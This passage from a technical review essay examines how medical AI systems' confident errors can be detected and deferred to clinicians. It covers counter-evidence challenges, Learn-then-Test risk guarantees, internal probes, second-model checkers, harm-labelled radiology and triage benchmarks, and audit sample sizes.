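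The check ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on the MMLU-Pro questions. One likely cause is that the extracted conclusions often restate the chosen option, as in the paper's worked example. Models can also repeat a bad reason. In one of the paper's cases, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight answers name *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and all eight explanations make the same assumption.

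In the second check, the model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its own answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The system then runs the question eight more times, with the documents in the prompt and an instruction to change the answer only if the evidence warrants it. In the pneumonia case, the question already contained the deciding fact. The model searched for information on infections caught in hospital, and all eight new answers switched to the correct one, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

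Most wrong answers did not change when challenged. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and for 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. On MedQA, the rates were 14.0% and 4.2%. If a clinic reviewed only the MedQA answers that changed, it would check about 41 of the 746 unanimous answers, including 14 errors. The other 86 errors would go unreviewed, and the error rate among accepted answers would fall only from 13.4% to about 12.2%.

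The retrieved evidence seems to cause the changes. When Wang and colleagues told the model to reconsider but gave it no documents, none of the 746 majority answers changed. With unrelated documents, 1.0% of the wrong answers changed. With the real counter-evidence and a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones changed. The results also depend on how easily the model changes its answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones, so a clinic using it would catch more errors but also review many more correct answers.

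Counting how many of the eight new answers stay the same gives a finer score than checking whether the majority changed. Combined with the check on reasons, this score had an AUROC of 0.685 on MedQA's unanimous answers. The average probability of the generated text, which the system already has, did about as well on the same answers (0.680). Across all MedQA questions, however, it ranked answers worse than chance (0.40), so it can't replace a full deferral system. Using it together with the two checks raised the AUROC on unanimous answers to 0.73. The challenge adds a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds the system needs to answer, so a clinic might reasonably try the average probability first.

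These results count against the strongest version of the critics' view. Unanimous wrong answers carry some sign of error, as the earlier work with raw scores on trivia questions also found. But the sign is faint, and no one has yet shown that it is clearer in larger models or free-text answers.

### How a guarantee works

Even a weak signal can support a guarantee about the answers that a system accepts. Wang and colleagues use a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test, which works as follows:

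1. The clinic collects questions from its own practice, runs the system on them and has someone mark each answer right or wrong.
2. It chooses an error limit, such as 15%, and a list of candidate thresholds. Wang and colleagues use 20, which accept from 5% to 100% of the answers.
3. For each threshold, it counts the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, E.
4. It calculates the chance of seeing E or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. This is the binomial probability Pr[Bin(n, 0.15) ≤ E]. A small value is evidence that the true rate is lower.
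5. It corrects for the number of tests, because with many thresholds one may look safe by luck. Wang and colleagues run 40 tests, 20 for questions with immediate agreement and 20 for those with later agreement. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, each test needs a probability of at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125.
6. Among the thresholds that pass, it picks the one that accepts the most answers. If none passes, every question goes to a clinician.

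The correction makes the test strict. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labelled answers and the error limit is 15%. A system exactly at the limit would average 30 errors. In a single test, the threshold would pass with 21 errors. After the correction for 40 tests, it passes only with 15 or fewer, an observed error rate of at most 7.5%.

With a 15% limit, the method accepted 55.3% of MedQA's unanimous answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. At these rates, it would accept about 413 of the 746 unanimous answers, including about 37 errors, and send the other 333 to review, which would catch the remaining 63 errors. Reviewing 333 answers at random would catch about 45 errors, so using the signal catches about 18 more.

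Only 13.4% of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong, so a clinic could have released all of them and stayed within the 15% limit. The method held some back because about 370 labelled questions were too few to prove that releasing everything would meet the limit. When Wang and colleagues increased the labelled questions to 875, the share of accepted answers rose to 89.2%, although the signal had not changed.

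A 10% limit is a better test of the signal because it is below the 13.4% base rate. With the original labelled questions, the method could not accept any unanimous answers at that limit. With 875 labelled questions, it accepted 21.9% of the unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those it accepted were wrong. The signal can therefore pick out a safer group, but a clinic would still have to review nearly four in five unanimous answers.

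A guarantee on selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can hold even when the system catches almost no confident errors. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model with medical training, got 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers wrong. With the risk limit set at 15%, the method accepted 99.7% of those answers, including nearly all the wrong ones. The guarantee held because the error rate was already below the limit. To know how many confident errors it catches, a clinic also needs to measure error recall.

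### What 1,000 labelled questions buy

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured what a hospital could achieve with a given number of labelled questions. They tested five open models on three sets of questions about medical images, and the models got between 31% and 72% of the questions right. The results therefore don't carry over directly to stronger models or to text questions.

A hospital with no labelled questions might pick a threshold such as 0.8. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this with two probes trained on everyday photographs. The threshold accepted at least one answer in 28 combinations of model, probe and question set. In 12 of those, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong, and in the worst one 72.3% were wrong.

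Choosing the threshold from labelled questions without a statistical test was no better. The researchers picked the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping the error rate on the labelled questions at or below 20%. On new questions, the chosen threshold broke the 20% limit in 409 of 778 cases, because a search over many thresholds tends to find one that did well by luck. Thresholds that passed Learn-then-Test broke the limit in only one of 210 cases, with an error rate of 20.3%. This is good evidence that the strict test is worth using, even though it accepts fewer answers.

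A hospital can use all its labelled questions to test thresholds, or use half to retrain the probe on its own kind of images and the other half to test thresholds. The table shows the share of answers accepted at a 20% limit when a single threshold covers all five models.

| Question set | Labelled questions | Original probe, all labels used for the threshold | Retrained probe, half the labels used for the threshold |
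|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of image) | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

A hospital with 1,000 labelled questions could release a little over a third of the SLAKE answers, and up to a fifth of those could be wrong. With 250 or fewer, it could release none.

At a 10% limit, no shared threshold passed in the main comparison. One passed when the researchers used only a quarter of the labels for retraining, but in just one of five random samples of labelled questions. At a 5% limit, no threshold passed in any of 462 settings, whether it was shared by the five models or set for a single model.

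Most hospitals would use one model, and the best single models did better. InternVL3.5-14B with a retrained probe could release 70.0% of its SLAKE answers at the 20% limit. At the 10% limit, it could release 26.9% on average, but none in at least one of the five samples. Retraining can waste labels when the original signal is good. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could release 48.7% of its SLAKE answers using the original probe, but only 5.1% after half the labels went into retraining.

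Strict limits require many labels and an accurate model. Under the test that Khanmohammadi and colleagues use for single models, a threshold must accept at least 168 labelled answers to pass at 5%, even if all of them are correct, and more if any are wrong. Such a group is hard to find when the best model gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

Such a guarantee may therefore still be possible, despite the failure at 5%. On the licensing exam described earlier, only about 2% of the answers accepted on GPT-4o's token probability were wrong. If GPT-4o did equally well on 1,000 labelled questions from a clinic, the same threshold would easily pass at 5%. However, a clinic's real questions may be harder than exam questions.

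### What a guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits an average, so it can't identify which accepted answer is wrong. It also holds only with a stated probability, usually 95%, so up to one clinic in 20 that follows the procedure correctly could end up with a threshold that breaks the limit.

An average error rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one specialty. When Wang and colleagues broke down their results at the 15% limit by specialty, 19.1% of the accepted emergency medicine answers were wrong, compared with 4.0% in endocrinology. There were only 42 unanimous emergency questions, so the exact rate is uncertain. A clinic could set a separate threshold for each specialty, but it would need labelled questions from each one.

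A guarantee also requires new patients and questions to resemble the labelled ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that it no longer applies after a change of scanner, patient mix or style of question, and that the hospital must then label questions and test again. A new guideline could also invalidate the guarantee in text question answering, because answers that were right when a clinician marked them may have become wrong.

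Even without such a change, the labelled questions may be less varied than they look. SLAKE has nearly 12 questions for each image, and its images appear in both the labelled and the test questions. When the researchers required the guarantee to hold for new images, the share accepted fell from 37.6% to 30.6% with the retrained probe and from 6.8% to zero with the original probe. Similarly, a clinic learns less from labelling ten questions about one patient than from labelling ten questions about ten different patients.

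The guarantee also depends on how answers are marked right or wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to mark them. It agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers, but the annotator was not a medical expert.

Finally, every error adds one to E, whether it is a wrong name for an imaging view or a missed tumour. A system could therefore meet its limit even if most of its errors were serious, or exceed it with errors that would harm no one.

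### Signs inside the model

Supporters of better signals put much of their hope in internal probes, because a probe doesn't depend on the model's answers varying. The clearest result in their favour comes from outside medicine. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers written in advance. The researchers fed these answers to the models, recorded the internal state at the last token and trained a probe to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

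In the four models used to compare the methods, signals based on the output did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy scored 0.58 and the probe 0.94. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the same model's output signals did about as well as its internal state. The probes' advantage therefore appears on falsehoods a model may have learned from its training text, which critics say should be the hardest to detect.

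The probe can be very simple. Cho and colleagues averaged the internal states for right answers and for wrong ones, then checked which average a new answer's state was closer to. This worked about as well as a trained classifier. Pushing Qwen2-7B's internal state towards the "right" side while it was answering cut its error rate from 56% to 52%. Pushing the other way raised it to 61%, while pushing in random directions changed it little. The probe seems to detect something that influences the model's answers.

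One reason for caution before using such a probe in a clinic is that the models were reading prepared answers, not writing their own. A model may never have given the wrong answer that a researcher wrote, and recognising such an answer is easier than recognising a mistake the model has just made with high confidence. Cho and colleagues leave tests on a model's own free-text answers to future work.

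A probe may also fail on new kinds of question. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, and on a fourth they ranked wrong answers above right ones. Training on several sets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, all of which had been trained to follow instructions. A medical probe would probably need training examples from many specialties and kinds of question.

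Results on medical images are similar. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study, retraining a probe on local SLAKE questions raised its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.835. But a classifier given only the question and its dataset labels, without the image or the answer, reached 0.786. Much of what the probe learns may therefore be which kinds of question the model finds hard. That helps a clinic, but it won't expose a confident error on a question that looks easy. The retrained probe still did better at the 20% limit, where it allowed the release of 37.6% of answers, compared with 13.3% for the question-only classifier.

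The probes also did not detect when a model wasn't using the image. The researchers replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and looked for answers that stayed exactly the same. Those answers were less accurate than the others, but none of the trained probes gave them significantly lower confidence, either before or after retraining.

Training a model to state its confidence better also works less well on questions from other benchmarks. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained MedGemma-4B to match its stated confidence to how often it was right over ten attempts, both with the image and with a black rectangle in its place. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.93 on new questions from the training benchmark, 0.64 on a second benchmark, and 0.51, no better than chance, on the expert-level MedXpertQA. Every competing method also scored close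 to chance on MedXpertQA. The model got fewer than a quarter of the MedXpertQA questions right, so the training helped little where the model was wrong most often.

### Looking for the missing fact

*KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to reduce errors caused by missing facts by looking for those facts before it gives a diagnosis. It uses GPT-4 and a network of more than 100,000 medical relationships taken from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines. In each test case, the system starts with a simulated patient's age, sex and main complaint. It retrieves relationships linked to these facts, ranks them by relevance and then either asks the patient another question or gives an answer.

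Dang and colleagues use "abstention" to mean asking another question, and their system, KnowGuard, sends no cases to a clinician. It keeps asking questions until it is ready to answer. Its strongest version got 72% to 74% of cases right, depending on the question set. The best competing method, in which GPT-4 judges whether it has enough information, got 65% to 73% right. KnowGuard also needed fewer rounds of conversation, five to seven compared with 12 to 14.

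Retrieval alone does not explain the improvement. A rival method that placed whole documents in the prompt answered after one to three rounds and got 57% to 59% of cases right. Dang and colleagues attribute this to information overload and premature answers. If they are right, adding medical text to a prompt could produce more confident errors unless the system also works out which facts about the patient are still missing.

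KnowGuard still got more than a quarter of the cases wrong. The paper reports accuracy and the number of rounds, but not the error rate at different confidence levels, so a clinic can't tell how many of those errors a confidence threshold would catch. GPT-4 also makes the final decision on whether the evidence is sufficient, and it could misjudge that evidence. The tests also used simulated patients who always tell the truth.

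### A second model as checker

A clinic could also give each question to a second model and send it to a clinician whenever the two models disagree. This could catch a falsehood that the first model repeats every time, unless the second model has learned it too.

In the invented example from the start, the system accepted 770 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Suppose a second model answers the same 800 questions and disagrees with 77 of the right answers. If it repeats six of the 30 errors, the clinician reviews 101 disagreements and finds 24 errors. If it repeats 18, the clinician reviews 89 disagreements and finds 12 errors.

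| | Second model repeats 6 of 30 errors | Second model repeats 18 of 30 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews | 101 | 89 |
| Errors found | 24 | 12 |
| Errors still released | 6 | 18 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Without the second model, 3.75% of accepted answers would be wrong, so both versions help. But the second version still releases three times as many errors as the first.

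Two models may share errors because they were trained on much the same text, or because one wrong option is plausible. They can also agree by chance, depending on the answer format. On a four-option question, two models that are both wrong and choose at random among the three wrong options will agree a third of the time. Free text allows many more wrong answers, so chance agreement is less likely.

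The checker misses a confident error when it gives the same wrong answer as the first model. If the two models recommend different wrong drugs, their disagreement still sends the question to a clinician. A clinic can't work out how often the checker repeats an error from the two models' accuracy alone. It can measure this by running both models on labelled questions and counting how many of the first model's confident errors the checker repeats.

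Eight samples from one model are no substitute for an answer from a second model, because all eight reflect what the first model has learned. The second model should also answer before it sees the first model's answer. In the system that Wang and colleagues studied, later prompts include earlier answers and steer the model towards agreement, which makes that agreement less informative. An automatic judge that chooses answers for audit has the same weakness if it shares the first model's mistakes.

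### Evidence that would settle the dispute

In the decisive experiment, a leading model would answer new, open-ended medical questions, and clinicians would mark its answers. Researchers would keep only the answers that clear a strict threshold on a good existing signal, such as token probability. They would then add a new signal, send the most suspicious 10% of these accepted answers to a clinician and count how many of the remaining errors this caught.

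Random review would catch about 10% of the confident errors. If the new signal caught most of them, supporters could reasonably treat confident errors as mainly a measurement problem. If it caught only 15% or 20%, critics would be right that most of these errors can't be caught in practice, even if they are faintly detectable. Wang and colleagues' results are closer to the critics' prediction. Their challenge flagged about 5.5% of MedQA's unanimous answers and caught 14% of the errors. But they tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and internal probes have not yet been tested in a comparable way on a medical model's own confident errors.

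The new signal should also outperform alternatives that take little compute, such as the average probability of the text or a classifier that uses only the question. Any guarantee should set an error limit below the error rate the clinic would get by releasing every answer in the group, because otherwise the system could meet the limit without finding any errors.

Researchers should also report results by the cause of the error. Counter-evidence corrected the pneumonia diagnosis because the model had overlooked a detail in the question. It might help less with an outdated treatment if the retrieved documents are just as old, and it might not help at all if the error comes from a false entry in the patient's record.

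## How much harm passes unreviewed

An accepted answer can be wrong without hurting anyone. In an exam question about a newborn girl whose chest X-ray shows a small right lung and an abnormal blood vessel, the right answer is scimitar syndrome. One wrong option is an overlapping condition, and a doctor who believed it would manage the baby in much the same way. Another is a heart defect that calls for urgent surgical assessment. Both mistakes count equally toward selective risk and error recall.

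Even the second mistake does no harm if the surgeon looks at the scans and ignores it. The harm from confident errors therefore depends on how serious they are and how often someone acts on them. A fair number are tolerable if most are trivial, but a low selective risk is not very reassuring if deferral tends to miss the dangerous ones.

### Answers labelled by danger

The newborn's case comes from RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. For *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 169 of the questions from earlier collections and wrote 31 from published cases. A radiologist then reviewed all 865 answer options and marked 289 of them, a third, as "high-risk", meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter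 label, "unsafe", covers the 85 options that directly support something dangerous, such as sending a patient with a re-narrowed leg stent to bypass surgery without first trying to reopen the stent from inside the artery. Sixty-two of the questions have no high-risk option.

These labels depend on judgement. A second radiologist applied the same written rules and marked 69% of the options high-risk, including 269 of the 289 that the first radiologist had marked. The two agreed on only 60% of options and differed mainly over borderline ones. The error rates below would be higher with the second radiologist's labels.

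In spring 2026, 34 open-weight models answered every question, first with no help and then in five other set-ups. The researchers measured confidence by asking most models each question 20 times and using a form of entropy to convert the agreement among the answers into a number from 0 to 1. They call an answer dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, is labeled high-risk or unsafe, and has a confidence of at least 0.80. On a four-option question, a confidence of 0.80 requires at least 19 of the 20 answers to agree.

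Without help, the models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly on average. They made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions and were dangerously overconfident on 8.0%. So if a clinic sent only answers with confidence below 0.80 to a clinician, roughly two-thirds of the high-risk errors would go unreviewed.

In another set-up, the models first read a short explanation of the facts behind the right answer, which Wind and colleagues call clean evidence. Accuracy rose to 94.1%, high-risk errors fell to 2.6% and dangerous overconfidence fell to 1.6%. No clinic could reproduce this, because the radiologist who wrote the explanations knew the answers. Even with these explanations, about three-fifths of the remaining dangerous errors scored above the confidence threshold, so they would not have been sent to a clinician.

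| Confidence threshold | Fewest answers out of 20 that must agree (four options) | Dangerous overconfidence, no help | Dangerous overconfidence, clean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or 0.70 | 14 or 17 | 8.0% to about 12% | 1.6% to about 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 19 | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 | 20 | 7.5% | 1.4% |

The top row gives limits rather than measured values, because a lower threshold can only add unreviewed errors, and their total can't exceed the number of dangerous errors. The bottom row uses the rates that Wind and colleagues report at a threshold of 0.95. The rates at 0.90 and 0.99 should be the same, because one dissenting answer in 20 lowers confidence below 0.90.

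Requiring complete agreement removes only about one in 16 of the dangerous errors that pass at 0.80. This supports the critics' argument about repeated falsehoods, but we can't infer from it how token probability or a probe would have done on the same errors.

Looking up documents helped less than the clean evidence. With passages from a radiology reference site, dangerous overconfidence fell to 5.7%. A more elaborate pipeline, which searched in several steps and wrote a report for the model, raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% but brought dangerous overconfidence back up to 8.0%. With this pipeline, 18 of the 34 models were dangerously overconfident more often than with no help.

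Results for individual models also show why unreviewed harm may not fall as much as errors do. The table converts the published rates for questions answered without help into counts out of 200.

| Model | Right answers | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 69% | 27 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70% | 28 | 18 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 80% | 16 | 6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 10 | 10 |

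Gemma-4-31B made 17 fewer high-risk errors than Qwen-3-4B, but a clinic with a deferral threshold of 0.80 would release only two fewer without review. It would release the fewest with Qwen-3-32B, which was less accurate than Gemma, so choosing among these models on accuracy alone would let more high-risk errors through. The comparison is rough because the counts are small and the last two columns come from slightly different procedures (a single answer and a majority vote).

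The worst failures also clustered in a few questions. On one, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. When Wind and colleagues grouped models into panels of three, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. A clinic that used a second model as a checker would miss errors like these.

### Are confident errors the worse ones?

Researchers could answer this directly by sorting wrong answers by confidence and comparing the share of serious errors in each group. Wind and colleagues come close to this comparison, but none of their measures includes the harmless errors above the confidence threshold. They have released the models' outputs, so the comparison would not need a new experiment.

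Average confidence suggests little difference between high-risk errors and wrong answers in general. With no help, mean confidence was 94.9% for right answers, 86.8% for all wrong answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. In the three other set-ups with comparable figures, it was one to three points higher for high-risk errors than for wrong answers in general. For unsafe answers, the stricter category, confidence was lower than for other wrong answers in some set-ups and higher in others. Confidence seems to contain some information about whether an answer is wrong and almost none about how dangerous it would be.

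*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) provides a clearer case of severe errors with high stated confidence. The chatbots read messages that contained all the facts needed to judge urgency, chose one of four urgency levels and rated their confidence. In 23 responses, a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was, and every time it rated its confidence as high. A clinic that used this confidence rating to decide which answers to send to a clinician would have released all 23 without review.

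But 95.6% of all 1,665 ratings were high. Even if confidence had nothing to do with severity, all 23 errors would have had high ratings about one time in three. So the result shows that the rating is useless for deferral, but it doesn't show that the chatbots were especially sure of their worst mistakes.

For now, the most defensible assumption is that confident errors are about as serious as other errors. A clinic could try to reduce harm by setting a higher confidence threshold for questions where a mistake would be dangerous, as Chow's cost rule implies. On RadSaFE-200, however, most of the dangerous errors that passed the 0.80 threshold had unanimous answers, so raising the agreement threshold would catch few more.

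### Harm from what the answer leaves out

Multiple-choice tests can count only wrong choices, but free-text advice can also be dangerous because it leaves something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures both kinds of error. It has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each case that change details that shouldn't affect the advice.

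For each case, at least three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harmful omission. A rating of 3 or less means the action would do more harm than good, so recommending it is a harmful commission. Errors are graded as mild, moderate or severe, with ratings further from the middle indicating more severe errors. An error counts as severe only if all the raters agreed that it was. In the benchmark's main score, a severe error has 24 times the weight of a mild one and three times the weight of a moderate one.

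In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion after giving her drugs to prevent a reaction. That recommendation is dangerous, but it is at least explicit, so a reader can see it.

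Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in 20 general models and four medical tools that search reference sources. Depending on the system, advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The study didn't measure confidence, but there is reason to doubt that the usual confidence signals would flag an omission. Token probability covers only the words the model wrote, and agreement between repeated answers doesn't reveal an omission if they all leave out the same urgent test.

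The omission figure may be inflated. A language model graded the advice and often scored an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. These omissions cause harm mainly when the reader treats the advice as complete. A doctor who wanted only a second opinion might order the missing test anyway, but a patient at home probably wouldn't know about it.

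### Emergencies told to wait

Patients also ask chatbots whether they need to see a clinician. Researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool from OpenAI, by writing 60 scenarios and varying details such as the patient's race or insurance to produce 960 responses. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait.

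Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the exact figure, 51.6%, is based on 64 responses rather than 960. These covered just four scenarios, two about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The tool failed to send patients to the emergency department in 28 of the 32 asthma responses, but in only five of the 32 ketoacidosis responses.

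Fraile Navarro and colleagues also object to the format. The prompt forced the tool to choose one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message and ruled out clarifying questions. They gave the same four scenarios to six other models:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
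| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text failure fell into the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the symptoms returned. A physician on the team considered such advice safe in the two sampled emergency answers, and disagreed with the original test's classification of the asthma case as an emergency.

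The criticism makes 51.6% a less reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients. It doesn't show that the tool is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. Their check of the answers also relied on one physician, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

The test is evidence that a chatbot's mistakes can be serious, because delaying care for a severe asthma attack can be fatal. The prompt required a numerical confidence score, but Mount Sinai reports no results for it, so we can't tell whether these errors were confident or how many a confidence threshold would have caught.

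### From accepted errors to serious harms

A clinic can combine these quantities into a rough estimate:

serious harms = questions × coverage × selective risk × share of accepted errors that are serious × chance that someone acts on the answer

Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of accepted errors. On licensing exam questions, with token probability as the signal, GPT-4o had 71.7% coverage and a selective risk of 2%. At those rates, 100,000 questions would produce about 1,430 accepted errors (100,000 × 0.717 × 0.02).

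Nobody has measured what share of these errors are serious or how often someone acts on them, so the table's values for both are assumptions. For the serious share, 7% is the share of wrong answers on RadSaFE-200 that were unsafe, 45% is the share that were high-risk, and 20% lies between them. For the chance that someone acts on an error, 10% might suit a careful clinician who reads every answer, and 90% might suit a patient at home. The middle value, 40%, is close to how often physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial seem to have reached a wrong diagnosis after flawed advice.

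| Assumed share of accepted errors that are serious | 10% acted on | 40% acted on | 90% acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 20% | 29 | 115 | 258 |
| 45% | 65 | 258 | 581 |

The result ranges from 10 to 581 serious harms per 100,000 questions. Statistical uncertainty in the exam result would change the number of accepted errors by only a factor of less than two, from about 1,000 to 1,900. A clinic would therefore improve the estimate more by studying which errors are serious and who acts on them than by measuring selective risk more precisely.

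The table probably overstates harm in one respect, because it counts every serious error that someone acts on as a harm. A high-risk label means only that harm is plausible, and a later test or a second doctor may correct the error. The table leaves out the 28,300 questions that go to a clinician, who will get some of them wrong.

A bigger problem is that patients' questions differ from exam questions. Patients leave facts out, describe symptoms vaguely and sometimes ask the wrong question. Selective risk could easily be several times higher, and if it were 10%, every number in the table would be five times as large. But many everyday questions have lower stakes than exam questions, so a smaller share of the errors might be serious.

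If 45% of GPT-4o's accepted errors on exam questions were serious, the system would release about 645 serious errors per 100,000 questions. On RadSaFE-200, the average rate of dangerous overconfidence was 8.0%, or 8,000 per 100,000, and even Qwen-3-32B's rate was 3.0%, or 3,000 per 100,000. The models, questions and confidence signals all differ, so these figures are not forecasts for a clinic. But a hospital that planned around the exam figure could underestimate serious errors on specialist questions by a factor of ten.

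### Compared with ordinary care

These numbers would be less concerning if doctors working without the system caused as much harm or more. Published rates of medical error are a poor comparison because they cover other patients and define harm differently. A fair comparison would grade doctors and the system on the same cases in the same way. The Mount Sinai test did not do this, because physicians set its correct answers but, by the hospital's account, did not take the test themselves.

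Wu and colleagues did make such a comparison. They gave 101 generalist physicians in the US six of the benchmark cases each. The physicians could use the internet and reference works but no AI for two cases, could also consult GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. The same grading system scored the physicians' written plans and the models' advice.

Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. So on these cases, unreviewed advice from a strong model compares well with a generalist's unaided plan, at least by a measure that rewards completeness.

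The cases may be the kind that generalists handle worst, since each began with a primary care doctor who needed a specialist's help. In practice, doctors can also examine the patient and ask questions. The study had no confidence signal, so we can't use it to compare a model's accepted answers with a doctor's. Accepted answers should be better than the model's average answer, so that comparison would be more favourable to the system.

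Some people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask instead. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model they tested. That is the relevant comparison for people with no other source of care, but it would be misleading for a patient whom a chatbot persuaded to stay at home instead of going to an emergency department.

### Measuring harm to patients

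None of these studies followed patients after a system released a wrong answer. RadSaFE-200 and the triage tests use written questions, and Wu and colleagues warn that their harm rates are not rates of real clinical events. No published study appears to have measured patient harm from accepted answers.

A first step would be to estimate what share of accepted errors are serious. Clinicians could grade accepted answers to real questions and rate each error's severity without seeing the model's confidence. About 100 errors would be enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. At a selective risk of 2%, clinicians would need to grade about 5,000 accepted answers to find that many errors.

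Measuring harm itself would take a trial. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the deferral system or to continue with ordinary care. For each question, the system would record the answer, its confidence and whether a clinician reviewed it. Several weeks later, reviewers who didn't know which group a patient was in would check the medical records, and perhaps call the patient, to find out what treatment followed and whether it did harm. The researchers could then compare total harm between the groups and, within the deferral group, trace how much came from answers the system didn't send to a clinician.

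If ordinary care caused 258 serious harms per 100,000 questions and the system halved that rate, such a trial would need about 18,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole clinics to each group would raise that number, because patients at the same clinic tend to receive similar care.

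## Whether errors can be found among accepted answers

A clinic that already uses deferral can investigate how many of its accepted answers were wrong without waiting for a trial, but it can't work this out from its records of deferred questions. In the invented example from the start, the clinician reviews 200 deferred answers and finds 70 errors. Those results would be the same whether the other 800 answers contained no errors, 30, or 200. The clinic can't assume that 35% of the accepted answers are wrong, because it chose the deferred ones for their low confidence scores.

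Extrapolating from the error rates of deferred answers can miss errors among the accepted ones. If half the answers with a score of 0.5 are wrong, 30% at 0.6 and 15% at 0.7, the trend suggests that the error rate approaches zero above the threshold of 0.80. Errors that come from missing knowledge may follow this trend. But a falsehood that the model has learned can score 0.95, and the trend below 0.80 can't be used to estimate how many of those there are. Complaints don't provide that estimate either, because patients often can't recognise a wrong answer.

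A clinic can choose accepted answers at random, each with the same chance of selection whatever its confidence score, and have a clinician check them. The share of wrong answers in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers), even if the confidence score is useless.

The sample and the deferral records together also give an estimate of error recall. Suppose the clinician checks 200 of the 800 accepted answers and finds eight errors. That suggests about 32 errors among all 800, so deferral caught 70 of roughly 102 errors, or 69%. With a sample this small, the true number of accepted errors could plausibly be from about 15 to 60, and recall from 54% to 82%.

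### How many answers to check

If a share p of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, a clinic that checks 100 answers has an 87% chance of finding at least one error. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, it needs to check about 3,000.

The same formula can be used to estimate an upper limit on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean audit one time in 20. When p is small, this rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

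| Answers checked | Chance of finding an error if 2% are wrong | If 0.5% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong | 95% upper limit if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 78% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

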